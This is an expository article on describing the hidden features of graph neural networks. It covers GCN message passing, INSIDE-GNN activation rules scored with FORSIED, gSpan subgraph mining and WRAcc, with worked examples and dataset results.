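# Describing the hidden features of graph neural networks with ego-graph patterns, and the limits of the pattern language

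## What does a hidden layer of a graph neural network compute?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network whose input is a graph, a set of nodes with edges between some of them. Chemists use GNNs to predict the properties of molecules, and other researchers apply them to citation and social networks. A GNN gives each node a vector of numbers and then repeatedly mixes that vector with those of the node's neighbours. The vectors between the input and the final answer form the hidden layers. After training, their components respond to particular features of a node's surroundings, such as a chemical group. These hidden features are learned, and they are hard to identify from the numbers alone. One way to find out what they are is to collect the nodes at which some components respond and look for a small subgraph that often appears around those nodes. How well this works depends on what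 the network computes and on what a small subgraph can express.

In a labelled graph, each node has a label from a fixed list. For a molecule, the nodes are atoms, the edges are bonds and the labels are chemical elements. Hydrogen cyanide, H–C≡N, is a graph with three nodes, two edges and the labels H, C and N. In the network, each atom starts with a vector that has one position per element, with a 1 at the atom's own element and 0 everywhere else. Every carbon atom therefore starts with the same vector, whatever molecule it is in.

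### Message passing

Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier networks for graphs follow one scheme, which they called message passing. In each round, which is one layer of the network, a node receives a message from every neighbour, adds the messages up, and computes its new vector from its old vector and the sum. The message can depend on both nodes' vectors and on the edge between them. Every node applies the same learned functions. After the last round, a readout function turns all the node vectors into one answer for the whole graph, such as "mutagenic" for a molecule. This answer must not depend on the order in which the atoms are listed.

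The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, is a simple case. The message is the neighbour's vector times a fixed number, and the update is a matrix multiplication followed by a cut-off at zero:

$$h_v^{\ell} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_\ell \sum_{w \in N(v)} \frac{e_{w,v}}{\sqrt{d_v d_w}}\, h_w^{\ell-1}\right), \qquad d_v = \sum_{w \in N(v)} e_{v,w}$$

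Here $h_v^{\ell}$ is the vector of node $v$ after layer $\ell$, and $N(v)$ is the set containing $v$ and its neighbours. The edge weight $e_{w,v}$ is 1 by default, and with these weights $d_v$ is the number of neighbours plus one. Training sets the matrix $W_\ell$. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero.

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_v d_w}$, called degree normalisation, keeps the sum from growing with the number of neighbours and weakens messages from nodes that have many neighbours themselves. Kipf and Welling count the node among its own neighbours before they normalise, because adding its vector afterwards can make values explode or vanish over many layers.

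*On GNN explanability with activation rules* (Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues, 2024) introduced INSIDE-GNN, a method that searches a trained GCN's hidden layers for components that are active together. The paper prints the GCN formula with the centre's own vector, $h_v^{\ell-1}$, inside the sum where the neighbour's vector, $h_w^{\ell-1}$, belongs. This must be a slip, because the sum would then equal the centre's vector times a positive number, which leaves its signs unchanged. Every carbon atom in the dataset would therefore activate the same components, whatever its surroundings. Kipf and Welling's own node-by-node version uses the neighbour's vector, as does the documentation for *torch_geometric.nn.conv.GCNConv*, a widely used software implementation from PyTorch Geometric.

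### One layer by hand

In this example, the graph is hydrogen cyanide and the layer has two components. All edge weights are 1, so the triple bond counts the same as the single one. Hydrogen and nitrogen each have one neighbour, so their $d$ is 2, while carbon has two neighbours and a $d$ of 3. For hydrogen or nitrogen, the layer therefore multiplies the atom's own vector by 1/2 and carbon's by $1/\sqrt{6}$, about 0.41. For carbon, it multiplies the atom's own vector by 1/3 and each neighbour's by 0.41.

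Training would normally determine $W$. For this example, we give component 1 the weights (0, 0, 1) on hydrogen, carbon and nitrogen, and component 2 the weights (1, 0, −1).

| Atom | Normalised sum (H, C, N) | Component 1 before ReLU | Component 2 before ReLU | Vector after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | (0.50, 0.41, 0) | 0 | 0.50 | (0, 0.50) |
| C | (0.41, 0.33, 0.41) | 0.41 | 0 | (0.41, 0) |
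| N | (0, 0.41, 0.50) | 0.50 | −0.50 | (0.50, 0) |

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues call a component active at a node when its value after ReLU is above zero. Component 1 is active at the carbon and the nitrogen, and is easy to describe as "there is a nitrogen here or one bond away". Component 2 is active only at the hydrogen. It is harder to describe because the carbon also has a hydrogen within one bond, but the nitrogen on the carbon's other side exactly cancels the hydrogen's contribution.

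Thresholding at zero loses information, since 0.41 and 0.50 both count as "active". The result is a table of ones and zeros with a row for every node of every graph and a column for every component. An activation rule is a set of components that are active together at some node, linked to one output class. The networks in the INSIDE-GNN experiments have three hidden layers of 20 components each.

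Zero is also a somewhat arbitrary boundary between on and off, because a layer can add a learned constant to each component. PyTorch Geometric's layer does this by default, but the formula above omits the constant. A constant of −0.45 on component 1 would switch it off at carbon and leave it on at nitrogen, changing the feature from "nitrogen within one bond" to "nitrogen".

### Why layer ℓ goes with radius ℓ

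A second layer repeats the operation on the new vectors, which are (0, 0.50) for hydrogen and (0.41, 0) for carbon. Hydrogen's second sum is half its own vector plus 0.41 times carbon's, which is (0.17, 0.25). The 0.17 comes from the label of the nitrogen, two bonds away. Each layer carries labels one edge further, so after $\ell$ layers a node's vector can depend only on the labels of nodes up to $\ell$ edges away.

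The ego-graph of radius $\ell$ around a node contains the node, all nodes within $\ell$ edges of it, and every edge between these nodes. In hydrogen cyanide, the radius-1 ego-graph of the hydrogen is H–C, and that of the carbon is the whole molecule. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues describe a feature of layer $\ell$ using only ego-graphs of radius $\ell$, so they never include an atom whose label could not have reached the central node's vector.

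For a GCN the match is close but not exact, because of the degree normalisation. The factor $d_w$ of an atom at the rim of the ego-graph counts all of that atom's bonds, including those that lead out of it. Suppose a component has weight 1 on hydrogen and −1.5 on carbon. At the hydrogen of hydrogen cyanide, its value before ReLU is 0.50 − 1.5 × 0.41, or about −0.11, so the component is inactive. In methane the carbon has four neighbours and its message is scaled by $1/\sqrt{10}$. The value at each hydrogen is then 0.50 − 1.5 × 0.32, or about 0.03, and the component is active. The hydrogen's radius-1 ego-graph is H–C in both molecules, so no description of that ego-graph can account for the difference.

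Message passing loses some of the information in a node's ego-graph. It keeps only the unfolding tree, which records all the walks that start at the node.

### What it means to contain a pattern

A pattern here is a small labelled graph, and the question is whether a larger graph contains a copy of it. Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2008), in *Mining Significant Graph Patterns by Leap Search*, give the usual definition. A subgraph isomorphism is a way of placing the pattern's nodes onto nodes of the larger graph such that

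- no two pattern nodes land on the same node,
- every node keeps its label, and
- every edge of the pattern lands on an edge with the same label.

If at least one such placement exists, the graph contains the pattern.

The pattern C–C–C is three carbons in a row, with hydrogens omitted. Propane, a chain of three carbons, contains this pattern. Ethane does not, because it has only two carbons and each atom in the pattern must match a different one. Cyclopropane, a ring of three carbons, also contains the pattern, because matching ignores the extra bond that closes the ring.

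A graph contains a pattern as an *induced* subgraph only if the copy has no extra edges, meaning that nodes without an edge between them in the pattern must map to nodes without an edge between them in the graph. Propane contains C–C–C in this stricter sense, but cyclopropane doesn't, because its first and third carbons share a bond. Ordinary containment ignores that extra bond. It requires only the pattern's bonds to be present, so a chain pattern also matches many rings.

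INSIDE-GNN uses ordinary containment, so a pattern matches an ego-graph that contains a copy of it. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues write of a "graph isomorphism" between the two, which read literally would require them to be identical. But they find their patterns by extending Yan and Han's *gSpan* algorithm, which lists the connected subgraphs that many graphs share, and this only makes sense if the pattern may be a part of the ego-graph. The definition also doesn't fix where the centre lies relative to the copy, so the pattern C–N can be true of a carbon, a nitrogen, or a third atom nearby.

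Testing whether one graph contains another is NP-complete, as Yan and Han note, so no known method is fast in every case. A pattern-mining algorithm has to run this test very many times, which is one reason to keep patterns small.

### Explaining a decision, describing a feature

Most work on explaining GNNs starts from a single prediction. The best-known method is *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019). It takes a trained network and one of its predictions, and assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every edge that feeds into the prediction. These numbers form a mask. Gradient descent adjusts the mask so that the network, run on the masked graph, still gives the predicted class a high probability, while a penalty keeps the mask small. The method then drops the edges with low values, and the remaining subgraph is the explanation. A second mask does the same for the node features.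 On molecules, the method picked out rings and NO₂ groups.

Such a mask applies to one input graph, and one that is right about one molecule may be irrelevant to the next. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues also point out that masks are easy to misread. A reader who sees a carbon inside the mask may conclude that carbon matters, even though carbon is just as common outside it. Ying and colleagues can merge the explanations of many predictions into a single prototype, which is more general but still describes the network's output.

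To describe a hidden feature, we take one or more components in the middle of the network and compare the nodes where they are active, across all graphs, with the nodes where they are not. *In pursuit of the hidden features of GNN's internal representations* (Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues, 2022) presents this as a deliberate shift from explaining the final decision to describing what the hidden layers capture. The result is a general claim, for instance that the nodes where components 3 and 7 are active mostly have a nitrogen with two oxygens within two bonds, so a single exception doesn't refute it. Such a claim doesn't explain why the network classified any particular molecule as it did.

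*A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) makes a similar distinction among GNNs designed to be interpretable. Some extract the critical part of a single input graph, and others learn structures that recur across graphs.

### Pattern languages

We need a pattern language to write general descriptions of nodes, and the choice of language limits what we can find. The language defines which descriptions we can write, when a description is true of a node, and how to score descriptions so that a search can rank them.

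Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues use two such languages. In the first, a description is a list of numerical ranges for properties of a node's position in the graph, such as its degree or the number of triangles it belongs to. It is true of a node if all the node's values fall within those ranges. In the second, a description is a small labelled graph, and it is true of a node if the node's ego-graph contains a copy. They score descriptions in both languages by weighted relative accuracy, which is higher for descriptions that are frequent and that hold more often in the target group than in the data as a whole.

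These choices can be made separately. Replacing ordinary containment with induced containment keeps the patterns the same but changes which nodes they are true of. A different score changes only which pattern scores highest. Yan and colleagues allow any reasonable function as the score.

The two components computed above show that whether a component can be described depends on the pattern language. Component 1 is active at the carbon and the nitrogen of hydrogen cyanide, and the one-node pattern N is true of exactly those two atoms. Component 2 is active only at the hydrogen, and no subgraph pattern describes it, because the hydrogen's ego-graph is part of the carbon's, so any pattern true of the hydrogen is also true of the carbon. The numerical language can rule out the carbon, which has two neighbours instead of one, but its properties do not include chemical elements, so it cannot distinguish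 the hydrogen from the nitrogen, which has the mirror-image position in the molecule. Combining the two languages gives a description that works for component 2, namely that the node has degree 1 and its ego-graph contains H.

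## How are ego-graph patterns found for a hidden feature?

INSIDE-GNN has two stages. The first uses only the network's activations to find small sets of components that are active together more often than expected. The second takes the nodes where such a set is active and searches for a description of their surroundings. A layer of 20 components has more than a million possible sets, so the first stage needs a good way to rank them.

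### Activation rules and their support

INSIDE-GNN searches each layer's activation matrix, a table of ones and zeros, for activation rules. A rule is written $A \to c$, where $A$ is a set of components and $c$ is a class. A node activates the rule if every component in $A$ is active at that node. The other components may be active or inactive (Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues, 2022, *What Does My GNN Really Capture?*).

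A graph activates the rule if at least one of its nodes does. The support of the rule is the set of activating graphs that the network predicts to be in class $c$, regardless of their true labels.

The toy example in the INSIDE-GNN paper has four graphs with 21 nodes in all, and a layer of six components. The rule is "components 1 and 6 → class 1". Both components are active at nodes 1 and 3 of the first graph and at node 2 of the second, and the network puts these two graphs in class 1. Component 1 is never active in the other two graphs, which belong to class 0, so the rule's support consists of the first two graphs.

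### Scoring a rule

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues rank rules using FORSIED, a data-mining framework by Tijl De Bie that scores a pattern by how surprising it is given what one already expects. Ranking rules by how often they hold would favour components that are active almost everywhere. A background model represents the prior expectations by assigning each cell of the activation matrix a probability $P(v,k)$ that component $k$ is active at node $v$.

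The background model starts with only the number of nodes that activate each component and the number of components active at each node. It gives each pair of node and component a probability of activation, and the expected totals for every node and component must equal the actual ones. Many probability tables satisfy this, and the method takes the one with maximum entropy because any other would add assumptions beyond the totals. Nodes with many active components, and components active at many nodes, then get high probabilities throughout.

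The information content of a rule adds up the surprise over the graphs in its support:

$$IC(A \to c) = \sum_{G \in \mathrm{Supp}(A \to c)} \; \max_{v} \; \sum_{k \in A} -\log_2 P(v,k)$$

The maximum runs over the nodes of $G$ that activate the rule, so each graph contributes only the value of its most surprising node. (The printed formula includes every node of the graph, but the paper's calculation uses only activating ones.) The quantity $-\log_2 P$ is the length in bits of the best code for an event of probability $P$, which is zero when the event is certain.

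In the toy example the sum has two terms.

| Graph | Node | $P$ for component 1 | $P$ for component 6 | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 or 3 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 2.03 |
| Second | 2 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 1.10 |
| Total | | | | 3.13 |

These probabilities look wrong for this rule. Component 1 is active at only 5 of the 21 nodes, but the paper's table gives it an average probability of about 0.65, which violates the requirement on column totals. The columns seem to be ordered from the most to the least frequently active component instead of from 1 to 6. Matching the columns to the correct components gives an information content of about 3.85. This error affects the illustration but not the method, and the figures below use the printed table.

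A rule with many components is harder for a reader to take in, so the method divides the information content by a description length:

$$DL(A \to c) = 0.6\,|A| + 1$$

The description length for two components is 2.2, so the toy rule scores 3.13 / 2.2, or about 1.42. The constant 0.6 is not determined by the data. It reflects what Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues call a slight preference for shorter rules. Adding a second component increases the description length by 37.5 per cent, so it is worth including only if it increases the information content by more than that.

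A rule should also distinguish the classes. The final score takes the ratio for the graphs of class $c$ and subtracts the same ratio for the graphs of the other class:

$$SI_{SG}(A \to c) = \omega_c\,\frac{IC(A, \mathcal{G}^c)}{DL(A)} - \omega_{1-c}\,\frac{IC(A, \mathcal{G}^{1-c})}{DL(A)}$$

Here $\mathcal{G}^c$ is the set of graphs that the network puts in class $c$. The weights $\omega$ correct for unequal class sizes. If the network puts 400 graphs in one class and 1,600 in the other, the smaller class gets a weight of 4 and the larger a weight of 1. In the toy example the classes are the same size and no graph of class 0 activates the rule, so the final score is still 1.42.

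Scores grow with the size of the dataset because the information content is a sum over graphs, while the description length doesn't depend on them. The method discards rules that score below 10, which is a stricter threshold for a dataset of 1,000 graphs than for one of 4,000.

### Finding one rule after another

The method searches for the rule with the highest score, adds it to the output, and updates the background model. The update sets $P(v,k)$ to 1 for every component of the rule at every node that activates the rule. The rule's information content falls to zero, and rules that overlap with it also score lower. In the toy example, the set of components 1, 2 and 6 holds only at nodes 1 and 3 of the first graph. Its score drops from about 1.01 before the update to 0.30 afterwards, because only component 2 still carries information at those nodes.

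The update removes only some of the redundancy, because it changes nothing for components outside the rule, even those active at almost the same nodes. Suppose component 3 nearly always fires together with component 1. After the method reports a rule containing component 1 but not component 3, the background model still treats component 3 as an independent event with its old probability, so a rule built on component 3 can score almost as well as before. The two rules then cover nearly the same nodes, and a description of one will usually fit the other. Redundancy can also arise between layers, since INSIDE-GNN mines each layer separately.

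The original method searches exhaustively for the best rule. It starts from the empty set and decides for each component in turn whether to include it. Two techniques shorten the search.

The first is closure, in which the search immediately adds any component that leaves the set of supporting graphs unchanged. In the toy example, component 1 alone has the same two supporting graphs as components 1 and 6 together, so the search goes straight to the pair. Closure also merges exact duplicate components, but not near-duplicates.

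The second is an upper bound on the score of any rule that extends the current set. The bound assumes the best for each part of the formula:

- In the target class, all graphs that activate the current set keep activating it as it grows, and they earn the information of every component that could still be added.
- The description length of this first term stays as short as it is now.
- In the other class, only those graphs count that would activate even the largest possible extension. They count with the information of the current components alone, divided by the longest possible description length.

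No real extension can meet all these assumptions at once, and none can score higher than the bound they give. If that bound is below the best score found so far, the search abandons the whole branch.

The process stops after ten rules for a given layer and class, or when the best remaining rule scores below 10, so a network with three hidden layers and two classes yields at most 60 rules. Even with pruning, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues' search took between three minutes and 59 hours per network. They concluded that this showed the method was feasible but did not show it was practical, and suggested giving up the guarantee of finding the best rule.

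### Faster rule searches

In *Improving the quality of rule-based GNN explanations*, Kamal, Vincent and colleagues (2022) followed that suggestion with two approximate methods. Both keep the same score and the same update after each rule.

Beam search builds rules one condition at a time, keeping only the 20 best candidates after each step. It stops at nine conditions and returns the best rule found at any step. With 20 components, it scores at most about 3,000 candidates, while an exhaustive search without pruning would score a million.

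Monte Carlo tree search works with partial rules, in which some components are still undecided. Each iteration selects a promising partial rule, fills in its undecided components at random, scores the complete rule, and credits the score to the partial rules that led to it. Later iterations more often select partial rules that have scored well. Kamal and colleagues run up to 100,000 iterations per rule.

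Both methods can also require a component to be *inactive*. The original rules either require a component to be active or ignore it. This third option raises the number of possible rules for 20 components from about one million to about 3.5 billion.

Beam search finished in under 20 minutes on every dataset. The gain from Monte Carlo tree search is less clear. The table gives running times in hours and minutes for the synthetic BA2 dataset and three sets of molecules. The first column of times comes from the original INSIDE-GNN paper.

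| Dataset | Exhaustive, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues | Exhaustive, Kamal and colleagues | Monte Carlo, Kamal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA2 | 0:03 | 2:22 | 0:37 |
| Aids | 1:26 | 11:14 | 14:24 |
| BBBP | 1:40 | 13:29 | 5:15 |
| Mutagen | 11:39 | 69:16 | 35:10 |

Kamal and colleagues report that Monte Carlo tree search is faster than exhaustive search on three of the four datasets. But their exhaustive runs took 6 to 47 times as long as those in the original paper, on the same model of processor and with the same limits on the number of rules. Compared with the original exhaustive runs, Monte Carlo tree search is slower on all four datasets. Neither paper explains the difference, so of beam search and Monte Carlo tree search, only beam search has a convincing speed-up.

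Beam search loses some quality in exchange. On the three molecular datasets, exhaustive search found the rules with the highest total score, Monte Carlo tree search came second and beam search third. On Aids, beam search found rules that hold at so many atoms that these atoms and their neighbours made up 73 per cent of the average molecule, compared with 12 per cent for the rules from exhaustive search. When a rule covers most of a molecule, there is little for the second stage to describe.

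On BA2, one approximate run with Monte Carlo tree search beat the exact method, exhaustive search. For the last layer and class 0, the first two rules scored 700 and 261 with exhaustive search, and 674 and 433 with Monte Carlo tree search. This is possible because the exact method finds the best *next* rule rather than the best set of rules, and a slightly worse first rule can leave room for a higher-scoring second one.

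Allowing inactive components helped on BA2 and, compared with the other approximate searches, on Aids. It didn't help on the other datasets, and on Mutagen, Monte Carlo tree search with inactive components took too long to produce any results. The larger search space still contains every rule without inactive components, so the poorer results must come from the search missing good rules. They don't show that inactivity is uninformative, and Kamal and colleagues consider the experiments too preliminary to determine how useful it is.

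In 2025, *ActiMine-GNN* (Raj and Mileo) replaced the search with FP-growth, a standard data-mining algorithm. It treats each node as a shopping basket that contains the node's active components, and lists the sets of components that occur in many baskets. FP-growth stores the baskets in a compressed tree, so it does not have to generate and test each candidate set separately. ActiMine-GNN keeps only the closed sets, which are those that would occur in fewer baskets if any component were added. It then ranks these sets by how strongly their presence in a graph predicts a class, and retains up to 100 per layer.

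A decision tree, at most four tests deep, combines these sets into rules. One of its rules for BA2 assigns a graph to class 0 if some node activates set 13 and some node, possibly a different one, activates set 27. An INSIDE-GNN rule can't express this, because all its components must be active at the same node. The tests can also depend on how many nodes activate a set.

Raj and Mileo criticise INSIDE-GNN's search because it may need a lot of computation, but they don't compare running times. As they define it, the tree is also trained on the datasets' class labels, not the network's predictions. On BBBP the network gets about a fifth of the test molecules wrong, so a rule that fits the labels may not fit the network's predictions. ActiMine-GNN also has no counterpart to the second stage, so it highlights the nodes where a set is active but doesn't describe what those nodes have in common.

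### From a rule to a description of its nodes

In the second stage, INSIDE-GNN turns each rule into a classification problem, where the positive examples are the nodes that activate the rule. It then looks for a description that is true of many positive examples and few negative ones, a task known as subgroup discovery.

The INSIDE-GNN paper defines the negative examples in one place as graphs in which no node activates the rule, and in another as all nodes that don't activate it. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues use the second definition in *What Does My GNN Really Capture?*. The choice can matter a great deal, for example when a rule holds at the nitrogen of hydrogen cyanide but not at the carbon. As with the hydrogen in the earlier example, every pattern true of the nitrogen is also true of the carbon. If all non-activating nodes are negative examples, the carbon counts against all these patterns.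 If only graphs without any activating node are negative examples, the carbon is excluded, and the pattern N may look like a perfect description.

The numerical pattern language starts from four properties of a node:

- the degree, which is the number of neighbours,
- the number of triangles the node belongs to,
- the clustering coefficient, which is the proportion of pairs of its neighbours that are themselves connected, and
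- the betweenness centrality, which measures how many of the shortest paths between other nodes run through it.

For each property the method also computes the sum and the mean over the node's neighbourhood, which makes twelve numbers per node. A description gives an interval for each number:

$$[a_1,b_1] \times [a_2,b_2] \times \dots \times [a_p,b_p]$$

An interval that includes all values imposes no condition, so most descriptions mention only two or three properties. The search uses pysubgroup, an existing Python library.

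With hydrogens omitted, the middle carbon of propane has degree 2 and clustering coefficient 0. Each carbon of cyclopropane also has degree 2, but its clustering coefficient is 1 because its two neighbours are bonded to each other. The description "degree 2 and clustering coefficient 0" therefore matches propane's middle carbon but no carbon in cyclopropane, while the subgraph pattern C–C–C matches both molecules.

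Betweenness centrality is an odd choice for describing a hidden layer because it depends on paths through the whole graph, while a node's vector in layer 2 depends on little that is more than two edges away. A description that mentions betweenness may fit the activating nodes well, but betweenness can only be a correlate of the hidden feature.

The subgraph language avoids this problem because its patterns describe only ego-graphs whose radius equals the layer's number. But there are far too many possible subgraphs to list in advance, so the method has to construct them as it goes.

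### Growing patterns with gSpan

INSIDE-GNN builds the patterns with a modified version of gSpan, Yan and Han's algorithm. gSpan starts with all single-edge patterns and extends them one edge at a time, either linking two nodes already in the pattern or attaching a new node. Extending a pattern never increases the number of ego-graphs that contain it, because every copy of the larger pattern includes a copy of the smaller one. So when a pattern becomes too rare, gSpan drops it and all its extensions.

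The search can also repeat work, because the same pattern can be built in several ways. For example, H–C–N results from adding a nitrogen to C–H or a hydrogen to C–N. Without a check for duplicates, the search would examine H–C–N twice, then all its extensions twice, and so on with each added edge.

gSpan solves this by writing each pattern as a code. It walks through the pattern depth-first, numbers the nodes in the order in which it reaches them, and records each edge as the two node numbers followed by the labels. H–C–N has four such codes, depending on where the walk starts and which way it turns (bond types omitted):

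| Walk | Code |
|---|---|
| From C, first to H | (0, 1, C, H), (0, 2, C, N) |
| From C, first to N | (0, 1, C, N), (0, 2, C, H) |
| From H | (0, 1, H, C), (1, 2, C, N) |
| From N | (0, 1, N, C), (1, 2, C, H) |

Codes are put in a fixed order by comparing them edge by edge, first by node numbers and then by labels. If labels are ordered alphabetically, the first code in the table is the smallest. In *Data Mining and Machine Learning*, Zaki and Meira call a graph's smallest code its canonical code. Two graphs have the same canonical code exactly when they are identical except for how their nodes are numbered.

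If gSpan reaches H–C–N by extending C–H, it gets the smallest code and continues. If it extends C–N instead, it gets the second code, which isn't the smallest, so it abandons the branch. Yan and Han proved that this misses no patterns, because every pattern further down that branch also turns up elsewhere under its smallest code.

They also restrict where a pattern may grow. New nodes may attach only to nodes on the rightmost path, which runs from the first node of the walk to the most recently added one. An edge that closes a ring must start from the most recently added node. These restrictions prevent many duplicates. On a set of 340 chemical compounds, gSpan took 10 seconds to find all subgraphs that occur in at least 6.5 per cent of the compounds, while an earlier algorithm took 10 minutes.

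### Scoring patterns with WRAcc

gSpan finds *frequent* patterns, but a frequent pattern may be just as common among the negative examples. Nearly every ego-graph in a set of organic molecules contains a carbon. INSIDE-GNN therefore scores patterns by weighted relative accuracy (WRAcc):

$$\mathrm{WRAcc}(P) = \frac{s}{n}\left(\frac{s_+}{s} - \frac{n_+}{n}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of ego-graphs, $n_+$ the number of positive ones, $s$ the number that contain the pattern $P$, and $s_+$ the number of positive ones that contain it. The bracket compares the proportion of positives among the ego-graphs that contain $P$ with the proportion among all ego-graphs. The factor in front gives more weight to common patterns.

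Suppose there are 200 ego-graphs, of which 100 belong to nodes that activate the rule. A pattern occurs in 90 of these and in 30 of the others. It then occurs in 120 ego-graphs, three quarters of them positive, and

$$\mathrm{WRAcc} = \frac{120}{200}\left(\frac{90}{120} - \frac{100}{200}\right) = 0.6 \times 0.25 = 0.15$$

A pattern found in all 100 positive ego-graphs and no others would score 0.25, the highest possible value. A pattern found in exactly the 100 negative ones would score −0.25. (Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues give the lower limit as −1, which the formula can't reach.)

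WRAcc can reach its maximum of 0.25 only if half the ego-graphs are positive. If the proportion is $p$, a perfect description scores $p(1-p)$, which is 0.0475 for a rule that holds at 5 per cent of the nodes. The INSIDE-GNN paper uses a cut-off of WRAcc > 0.1 to decide which patterns to show. This excludes even a perfect description of a rule that holds at fewer than about 11 per cent of the nodes. WRAcc values for different rules are therefore hard to compare unless the rules are about equally common.

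WRAcc also makes gSpan's pruning unreliable. The pruning depends on frequency being anti-monotone, meaning that it never rises as a pattern grows, but WRAcc can rise. Suppose that adding one edge to the pattern above removes 5 of its 90 positive ego-graphs and 25 of its 30 negative ones. The larger pattern occurs in 90 ego-graphs, 85 of them positive, and scores 0.20. A search for patterns scoring above 0.18 would miss it if the smaller pattern had been pruned for scoring only 0.15.

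The solution is to prune with an upper bound that *is* anti-monotone. INSIDE-GNN uses the smaller of two bounds. The first assumes that every ego-graph with the pattern is positive, and the second keeps the positive ones and assumes that the pattern becomes as rare overall as the search allows:

$$UB_1 = \frac{s}{n}\left(1 - \frac{n_+}{n}\right), \qquad UB_2 = \frac{s_+}{n} - \frac{m}{n}\cdot\frac{n_+}{n}$$

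Here $m$, which Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues set to 10, is the minimum number of ego-graphs in which a pattern must occur. The form of $UB_1$ shown here applies when $m \le n_+$. Both bounds can only fall as the pattern grows, because $s$ and $s_+$ can only fall. For the pattern with 90 and 30 occurrences, $UB_1$ is 0.30 and $UB_2$ is 0.425, so the search has to continue, since an extension might still beat the 0.20 found so far. A pattern that occurs in only 30 ego-graphs has a $UB_1$ of 0.075, which is below 0.20, so the search can drop it and all its extensions.

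The second bound matters when a rule is rare. If 10 of the 200 ego-graphs are positive, and a pattern occurs in 100 ego-graphs including 5 of the positive ones, then $UB_1$ is 0.475 and $UB_2$ is 0.0225. $UB_1$ is ten times the score of a perfect description, so it prunes nothing.

A tighter bound is possible in the balanced example. An extension of the first pattern can score at most 90/200 × 1/2 = 0.225, by keeping all 90 positive ego-graphs and losing all 30 negative ones. Looser bounds don't change which pattern scores highest, but they add candidates to the search, and each candidate requires further subgraph tests.

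For each rule, INSIDE-GNN reports only the subgraph with the highest WRAcc. Two rules that hold at slightly different nodes can easily share the same best subgraph, even when their second- or third-best subgraphs differ. DISC-GSPAN, a variant that Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues later used as a baseline, keeps some of these differences by returning the $k$ best subgraphs for each rule.

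## What did the patterns found in trained networks show?

In 2022, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues tried INSIDE-GNN on six datasets with two classes each. One dataset, BA2, consists of synthetic random graphs, each with a small motif attached, either a ring of five nodes or a "house" (a square with a triangle on top). The other five come from chemistry and biology. The classes concern mutagenicity in Mutagen, passage from the blood into the brain in BBBP, and possible activity against HIV in Aids. The graphs in DD and Proteins represent proteins.

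For each dataset they trained a three-layer GCN on 80 per cent of the graphs and then mined up to 60 rules from it.

| Dataset | Graphs | Average nodes | Test accuracy | Rules found | Language used to describe them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2 | 1,000 | 25 | 0.97 | 20 | Node properties |
| Aids | 2,000 | 16 | 0.99 | 60 | Subgraphs |
| BBBP | 1,640 | 24 | 0.79 | 60 | Subgraphs |
| Mutagen | 4,337 | 30 | 0.79 | 60 | Subgraphs |
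| DD | 1,168 | 268 | 0.69 | 47 | None reported |
| Proteins | 1,113 | 39 | 0.77 | 29 | None reported |

No dataset has descriptions in both languages, so the experiments can't show whether a rule that is hard to describe with subgraphs is easy to describe with node properties. BA2 allowed little choice of language because its nodes have no labels. In follow-up work, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues report that subgraph mining fails on BA2 and on Proteins, which has only three labels.

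Some of these networks are also not very good. In BBBP, 76 per cent of the molecules belong to one class, so the network's accuracy of 79 per cent is barely better than always guessing that class. The DD network classifies 93 per cent of its training graphs correctly but only 69 per cent of its test graphs. A rule from such a network may correctly describe a feature of the network that is useless for the task.

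Most rules hold at several nodes of a graph, and rules from the first layer hold at more nodes than those from later layers. The rules that best separate the classes come from the last layer. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues found some strongly class-specific rules on BA2, Aids, DD and Proteins, but the rules for Mutagen and BBBP separate the classes less well.

### Houses and rings

On BA2, the descriptions fit very closely. One rule from the third layer consists of six components. It holds in 474 of the graphs that the network classes as houses and in 16 of those it classes as rings. Its best description has four conditions:

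- the node has degree 2,
- its two neighbours have no edge between them,
- the node is not in a triangle, and
- the triangle counts in its neighbourhood add up to 1.

This description fits the floor nodes of a house. Each has two neighbours, the other floor node and a corner of the roof, and only the corner is in a triangle. The description has a WRAcc of 0.24 out of a possible 0.25.

One description for the ring class requires no triangle nearby and a total of 7 for the degrees of the node and its neighbours. This fits a ring node next to the point where the ring joins the rest of the graph, since 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. A floor node of the house has the same total (2 for itself, 2 for the other floor node and 3 for the corner of the roof), so the triangle condition is needed to tell the two apart.

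A description can fit a rule closely without being informative about the class. The highest score on BA2, 0.2475, is for a second-layer rule for the ring class, and its description is "degree 3". Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues acknowledge that some rules capture general properties of BA2 graphs.

The third layer has six descriptions for the house class, and four of them are true of exactly the same nodes. One requires the triangle counts in the neighbourhood to sum to 1 and another requires their mean to be 0.5, but these conditions are equivalent for a node with two neighbours. Both also exclude nodes inside a triangle, whose neighbours would raise the total. The four scores range from 0.227 to 0.240, so the rules being described probably don't hold at exactly the same nodes, but the pattern language doesn't distinguish between them.

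### How good is a WRAcc of 0.1?

A perfect description of a rule that holds at a share $p$ of the nodes scores $p(1-p)$. For an imperfect one, let $a$ be the share of the activating nodes for which the pattern is true, and $b$ the share of all other nodes for which it is true. Then

$$\mathrm{WRAcc} = p(1-p)\,(a-b)$$

The difference $a-b$ measures how well the pattern fits. A WRAcc of 0.1, the cut-off for showing a description, can therefore mean very different things:

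| Share of nodes that activate the rule | Highest possible WRAcc | $a-b$ when WRAcc is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| 12% | 0.106 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 0.0475 | Impossible |

In the top row, the pattern could be a rather poor description, true of 70 per cent of the activating nodes and 30 per cent of the others, but the same score is nearly perfect at 12 per cent.

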